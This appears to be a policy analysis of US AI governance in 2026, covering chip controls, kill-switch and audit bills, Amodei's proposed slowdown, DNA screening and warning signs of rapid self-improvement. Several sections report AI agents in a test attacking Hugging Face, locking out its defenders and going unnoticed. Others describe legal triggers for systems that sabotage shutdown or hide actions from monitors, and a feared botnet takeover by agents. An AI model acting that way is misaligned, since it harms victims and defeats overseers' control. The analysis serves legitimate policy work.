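| Chip export controls | Yes | Partly | Partly, as officials set the details | Limit; "modest" | "Modest" stated, limit inferred |
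| Voluntary evaluation before release | Slightly | Slightly | Partly, if by executive order | Accept | Stated |
| Compulsory approval before release | Yes | Yes | Not if Congress passes it | Drop | Stated |
| Emergency shutdown powers | Partly | Mostly not | Partly, as one official gives the order | Limit | Inferred |
| Negotiated slowdown | Yes | Yes | Depends on how governments agree it | Drop, except perhaps for self-improvement | Inferred |

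### State programmes, licences and bans

In 2024, a congressional advisory commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The project would restrict nobody if it only added public money, but it would be an extraordinary measure if the government forced companies to move their research into it. Even the version that only adds money fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's other arguments. They think rival states can match leading models within months, so the programme would gain a short lead at great expense. Its supporters could answer that a short lead may be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

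Current American bills mostly avoid licences for models. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would license the organisations that check AI companies, not the companies' models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

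Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks of this kind, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools to act earlier. Waiting for imminent danger makes the power less extraordinary under the three-part test, but also less useful, because an order to stop development may achieve little once a dangerous model has leaked.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. According to WLRN, their summary covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent as people usually frame it, and this definition would be hard to apply because officials would have to decide which abilities counted. AI already does better than most people at mathematics and worse at many ordinary jobs.

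A ban on open-weight models would take tools away from defenders as well as attackers. After the July attack, Hugging Face turned to Chinese models, presumably open-weight ones, to defend itself. An American ban might have kept Hugging Face from using those models, while criminals abroad could still have downloaded them.

### Chip export controls

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed export controls on hardware as an example of nonproliferation. In their 2026 reply, they took a milder view of the American controls on chips, calling them "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to protect a lead in innovation. They still doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. A policy that helps American companies stay six months ahead of Chinese ones may do nothing to stop a criminal gang from using a model that is already several months old.

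Events in 2026 partly support their prediction that enforcement has to keep tightening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the department put seven Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist. Members of Congress now want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

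But enforcement has not become steadily more draconian, because the government has also chosen to loosen the controls after months of lobbying. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

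### Vetting models before release

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply, the White House was rumoured to be preparing an order on voluntary evaluations. They considered this relatively mild for an extraordinary measure and said that, done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare. An executive order of this kind followed on 2 June. It bypassed Congress, but this matters little because participation is voluntary for developers.

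Washington has used other powers much more forcefully. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to a statement from two members of Congress in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. This restriction seems to have all three extraordinary features: officials acted on what the models could do, the restriction fell on the developer and its customers, and the department needed no new law. Export controls can therefore be much more severe when they apply to a finished model than when they apply to chips.

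Congress may make such blocking powers permanent. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine these powers with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that each restriction will lead to a stricter one as capabilities advance. They ask supporters whether they would also accept approval for every new release, or limits on researchers moving between countries. The question is reasonable, but a law with a clear threshold and an expiry date would partly address it.

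### Emergency shutdown powers

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, and the homeland security secretary could order developers to use it. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

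The secretary could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the response would have to be proportionate. Officials might first tell a company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself because the government would have no direct access to its servers.

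This is one of the less extraordinary restrictions, because the order follows misconduct by a specific system and applies to the company that runs it. It would still give one official a lot of power over a private business. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately in an emergency. He also thinks companies might do the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer.

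The Hugging Face attack supports his first point. Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI noticed what they had done, so no order could have stopped them. The bill might not have applied anyway, because the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders. A developer also cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers. The duty to build a working switch would still help a company that noticed trouble in time.

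Neither House bill has become law. Lieu's bill is in the Homeland Security Committee, and he wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. The FRONTIER Act is in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a November hearing (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without him.

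Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that this could revive stalled legislation. But Trump can veto any bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

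### Amodei's slowdown

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown comes from the head of a company it would restrict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of similarly misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies first, then limits agreed on by companies in democracies with help from their governments, and finally coordination with authoritarian states.

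In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The law would also set safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, to January (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*).

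A simple example shows how much a waiting period would slow self-improvement. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 180 days and must wait w days before using it for research. The newest model can then help for a share of the time equal to

1 − w / 180

The newest model would be in use 92% of the time with a 14-day wait and 50% of the time with a 90-day wait. The previous model, which may be nearly as good, would do the work the rest of the time. So even the longer wait would slow the loop without stopping it, and would give people three months to study each model before it is used.

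Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to a general slowdown, since it would restrict every leading developer, even those whose models had harmed nobody. They might accept a rule aimed at AI self-improvement. Narayanan has said that regulating closed-loop self-improvement, with no people in control, would be better than limiting computing power.

Amodei's timetable is a problem even for people who share his fears, because American companies could lose their whole lead over China if they alone slowed down. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in the second essay he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, or chip controls to hold it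 back, unless Chinese progress depends so heavily on American advances that slowing one would slow both.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump dismissed the idea in September and called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

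Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* on his blog, thezvi. He believes the American lead gives companies more room for caution, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam has the opposite worry. According to Freedom Bunker, he calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and thinks large companies would write the rules. His view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to concentrated control.

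### What a few months buy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should focus on preparing for everyone to have it. Measurements of open-weight models broadly support their estimate of the delay. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

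The value of four months depends on how quickly defenders use them. Suppose organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every m months. After a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−L / m)

If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are fixed every month, as might happen with phones, only about 6% are still vulnerable after four months. If fixing half takes twelve months, as it might for power stations, 79% are still vulnerable after four months and 67% after seven. Cutting that time from twelve months to three would reduce the share after four months to 40%. Delay therefore helps more when a government also improves its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they say that voluntary evaluations can give defenders time.

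People who expect AGI soon think a few months could matter far more than they did for earlier technologies. If Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, four months bring as much progress as eight once did. Amodei's botnet warning gave a range of only 6 to 12 months, so a four-month delay would add a third to two thirds to the time available. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Anthropic has already found more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, according to Punto Informatico, which suggests even six weeks of security work could be worthwhile.

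This is a serious reply to the claim that a delay of a few months is too short to be worthwhile. It supports short delays when someone has specific work to do in that time, such as software companies using early access to a model to fix their products. It gives much less support to a permanent ban on open-weight models, because the ban's drawbacks continue after the extra months have passed.

Governments are badly placed to use such a delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Narayanan and Kapoor also think American government has become slow and overly procedural, which helps explain why presidents find unilateral action tempting. If Congress takes a year to fund repairs at small water utilities, open-weight models will have caught up well before the money arrives.

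## Government measures the view would keep or expand

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do much more work that is worthwhile whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never, such as repairing the computers at a small water utility. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens to AI. The fourth group, which includes the open release of models, is a bet that AI will turn out to be a normal technology.

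"AI as Normal Technology" takes its definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways to govern a new technology. A government can analyse the risks in advance or restrict the technology as a precaution, but both require it to foresee the harm. It can make companies liable afterwards, but victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage developers. The fourth approach, resilience, means preparing to limit damage that nobody can predict in detail.

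### The four groups

General social resilience means protecting institutions that democracy needs and AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. One measure is to tax AI companies to fund journalism. Local newspaper reporters can, for example, check whether a recording of their town's mayor is fake. This is the vaguest of the four groups of measures, because no ministry could tell when the work was finished or how much of it AI had made necessary.

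Technical and institutional capacity includes research on risks, experts inside government, international cooperation and rules that make developers disclose what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hardly anyone knows how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its cases are the ones journalists found newsworthy. With better data, a police force could tell whether to spend its money on stopping fake emails or fake voices.

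Early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for people who defend computers are useful in any future. In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get AI-assisted "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. The clinic in the earlier example took 30 days to install a patch, but attackers needed only one day to exploit the flaw, so the clinic was exposed for 29 days. Hiring someone who installs patches within a week would cut that to six days at most.

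To guard against biological attacks, proponents of the view suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that authorities can find security gaps before attackers do. Governments could start on both measures without first settling how capable AI is.

The remaining measures help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They include promoting competition, releasing open-weight models, making AI widely available to defenders and having several regulators instead of one. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models during the July attack, which shows how an extra supplier can help a defender. But if one of those models were capable of taking over computers on its own, thousands of people would already have copies.

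Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously while getting better at changing course. That works for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but not for an open-weight model that has already been released. Staged release would keep the choice open for longer. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the start-up Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling after four outside organisations tested it. To see how dangerous the model could become, the company also trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. It is considering releasing future models in steps, first as an online service, then by letting customers retrain them, and only then as a download. The company says this is safe only if society's defences improve as quickly as the models.

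### Transparency, audits and incident reports

The American laws closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Illinois adopted with SB 315 in July 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day.

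Under the Illinois law, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year and report on each new model before deploying it. The law also protects employees who report violations. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

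The internal-use summaries matter because one of the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that applied only after release would not have covered it. But a reporting deadline only helps once somebody notices the incident, and OpenAI took a week to notice this one.

Illinois went further than the other two states on audits. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fines are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, so they will matter less to it than bad publicity.

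These laws fit the view well in that they restrict hardly anything a company can build or release, and they produce information that is useful to people with opposite expectations of AI. They fit less well in that the Illinois auditors check compliance, so a developer with an undemanding safety plan might pass while its models remained dangerous. The laws also focus on a few large developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to arise where people use AI. An audit of Anthropic will not show how an insurer uses a model to reject claims, or what a gang does with a model it downloaded free.

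Having several states as regulators is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by polycentric regulation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a patchwork that companies will have to deal with, although the shared template reduces the burden. If Senate negotiators succeed in overriding state AI laws, the patchwork will disappear and the audits may too.

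### Screening DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals in May 2026 included better screening of orders for custom DNA. Laboratories place these orders by sending a company a text file with the sequence they want. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening, the supplier compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. AI may help someone design a pathogen, but the design is harmless until somebody makes it. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis asked Congress in an open letter to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

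On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution can lose its funding over one researcher's violation and stay ineligible for up to five years.

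The policy's main gap is that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from anyone. Another gap, according to Kevin Esvelt of MIT, is that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, since those help against natural epidemics too.

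A rough calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then succeeds with probability

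1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

If nothing happens after a refusal, he can try again elsewhere, and after five suppliers his chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81

If the first refusal leads the police to the buyer, his chance of success stays near 28%. The new policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and this reporting may therefore do as much good as the screening. The calculation also assumes that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers are careless, and Monrad and colleagues aim to keep buyers uncertain about this.

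DNA screening has, to some degree, all three features in Narayanan and Kapoor's test of extraordinary measures: it restricts people before any harm occurs, it burdens suppliers and honest scientists, and the White House adopted it without a new law. They support screening anyway, and they can give good reasons. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that viruses can be rebuilt from synthetic DNA, so the case for screening does not depend on a contested belief about AI. The burden is also light, and it falls on a physical step that an attacker finds hard to avoid. The example suggests that a measure's burden and effectiveness can matter more than whether it has the three features.

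A law would remove the objection about bypassing Congress. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which would direct the commerce secretary to make suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen both orders and customers, regardless of who pays. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the session that begins in January. About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

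### Helping useful AI to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow, but they want governments to speed it up. They recommend spending on things that become more valuable as people automate more work, especially those that private firms have little reason to fund. Examples include worker training and open government data, which gives AI users access to information they couldn't get before. More reliable electricity grids would help both the companies that train models and those that run them.

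Clear law can also speed adoption. Electronic commerce grew more easily after a 2000 US statute made electronic signatures legally valid, and small drones spread rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. Unclear liability is a similar obstacle for AI. A hospital that does not know who pays when a diagnostic tool misses a case of sepsis has good reason not to buy the tool, even if it detects sepsis better than the hospital's doctors do.

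Badly drawn rules can have the opposite effect. A regulator that labels all of insurance "high-risk" puts software that reads scanned forms in the same category as software that rejects claims. If a rule recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions, a firm gets no credit for inventing a better form of human oversight that falls between the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that government agencies are, on the whole, too cautious about using AI themselves. People with questions about taxes or benefits will ask a commercial chatbot if the government offers nothing, and no official is responsible for those answers. But agencies can also move too fast. New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law, apparently because the city had tested it too little.

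"AI as Normal Technology" recommends stronger safety nets for people who lose work to automation, and these would become more urgent if the other adoption measures succeeded. If training, open data and clear liability cut the delay in adopting AI from thirty years to fifteen, workers would have half as long to adjust. A labour ministry that accepts the forecast that adoption will take decades should therefore not treat that timeline as fixed while other ministries are trying to shorten it.

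### What both camps accept

The joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen grew out of a workshop in July 2025. Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, that it would matter at least as much as the internet, and that the world of early 2029 would probably still look much like that of 2025.

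Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a prediction that already looks doubtful. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts from October 2026 come close enough to independent discovery to suggest that both sides may have been too cautious, although the manuscripts are not experiments and some may contain errors.

Their agreement on policy is more useful to governments:

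- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection.
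- Governments need their own experts to track AI and evaluate models.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it.
- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The auditing they describe goes further than the Illinois law, since it covers the safety of the models and begins before training ends. The federal government has done less. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had yet to see anything concrete from it on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers. The White House Accord of September mentions auditors but is voluntary.

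The two sides still disagree about what the shared measures can achieve. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that such controls would restrain a system far more capable than people, so they see these measures as only a start.

Their later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes much further. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could be done in those extra years, but the treaty conflicts with their view of what governments can enforce.

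### Too slow, and too hard for Washington

The dates of the measures so far support the objection that resilience will come too late. In 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast that self-improvement would start between 2027 and 2035. The DNA policy reaches full force in October 2027, Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the goals for DNA suppliers are set for 2030. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption. If self-improvement began in 2027, all of these measures would be unfinished.

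Partial resilience still helps somewhat, because each hospital that installs patches faster is safer immediately, while a half-finished licensing regime may stop nobody. The delay in building resilience is also a reason to start sooner. But both arguments assume that the defences would work against whatever arrives. If self-improvement produced an AI system that could get past any existing defence, patching every hospital by 2027 would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise, but a government that finds it even somewhat plausible will want more than resilience.

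Narayanan and Kapoor raise the objection about state capacity themselves, which makes it harder for them to answer. Restricting models takes one order to a few companies, while resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to pass warnings on to thousands of schools and utilities. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing such things well, partly because so many people can now block a decision.

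The problem is serious even for DNA screening, which both parties, the suppliers and the AI companies support. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that from 13 October suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. The government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. The national policy appeared three weeks after the suppliers' deadline and 15 months late. NIST must now write the standards and test the software, but only if it has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, doubts that it will get the funding.

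Illinois acted much faster. Senators filed the first amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026, both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May, with no votes against it in the House, and the governor signed it in early July. But writing a disclosure rule for a handful of rich companies is far easier than repairing thousands of water systems, and the state's emergency agency has yet to show that it can understand what the companies send.

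A weak government should probably begin with measures that reach many people through a small number of organisations. A software company that installs patches automatically can protect every clinic that uses its product, including those with no technical staff. A few dozen DNA suppliers are easier to inspect than every biology laboratory. These measures need less of the coordination that Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government lacks. They don't cover custom-built systems in old power stations, which someone will still have to fix one at a time.

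### Planning without choosing a side

Governments can start most of the shared measures now, without deciding when AGI will arrive. Officials can make the later decision to go further less arbitrary by specifying in advance what evidence would prompt it and what they would do in response. The risk of surprise is a reason to do this early. In its report on a 2025 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", while noting that experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are.

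The most detailed plan of this kind is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It was published in August with 23 recommendations, a month after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In their summary for Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much that automation would speed up AI progress. They call their recommendations "low-regret" because of that uncertainty.

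Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the seven categories that the recommendations fall into. Three of them, transparency about automated research, government expertise and resilience, closely match the no-regret groups. Another would steer computing power and staff towards defensive and commercial uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome this, unlike most ways of slowing AI research, because it would also speed adoption. Two more would prepare for an agreement by developing technology to verify what AI companies are doing and by using the American dialogue with China to work out guidelines. Governments would not have to sign anything, but they would have a way to check compliance if they later wanted a treaty.

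The remaining category, extending the American lead, is harder to call neutral. IFP's recommendations under or near this heading include tracking sales of American chips, protecting model parameters from theft, and ensuring enough electricity and data centres. Better grids and security are useful however AI develops. But a longer lead matters much more if a few months might be decisive, and building data centres faster could bring the dangerous research closer.

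The paper's measures would give a government information and options, but the government would still need to decide which information should trigger which option. Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents said in 2025 that they were working on metrics to tell which of their two predicted futures is coming before either arrives. The table gives invented examples of how a government might use such metrics.

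| Sign | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find two developers improving their models at over three times the old rate | Require developers to notify the government before using a new model for AI research |
| A developer trains a model through AI research that no person reviews | Bring a waiting period for new models into force |
| AI saves more than 4% of American working hours by the end of 2028 | Expand retraining and income support |
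| Attackers using AI shut down a regional power grid | Release emergency repair money and restrict access to the models involved |

The 4% figure comes from the two earlier projections of hours saved. The straight-line projection gives about 3.4% at the end of 2028 and the proportional one about 4.5%, so a reading above 4% would favour the proportional projection. The government should also set conditions for standing down. It could let some of its emergency powers expire if the share of hours saved is still below 3.5% and AI research has returned to its old pace.

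No sign will be fully reliable, so the cost of the response should depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose officials put the chance of early AGI at one in five, and that a certain sign appears 80% of the time if AGI is close and 20% of the time if it is not. After seeing it, they should raise their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

With a second, independent sign of the same quality, the probability that AGI is close would rise to 80%. But if AGI is close, both signs appear only 64% of the time, so a government that always waited for both would miss more than a third of the cases in which it needed to act. It could reasonably take cheap steps, such as hiring inspectors, after one sign and wait for the second before taking costly ones.

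The signs would rarely be independent, because much of the evidence would come from the same few companies. METR, for instance, could estimate Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic gave it access. The Illinois law will give officials summaries of how developers use their own models, but it exempts some of that information from public disclosure. Congress would probably need to give federal evaluators a right to the underlying data before it could make any national law depend on the first two signs in the table.
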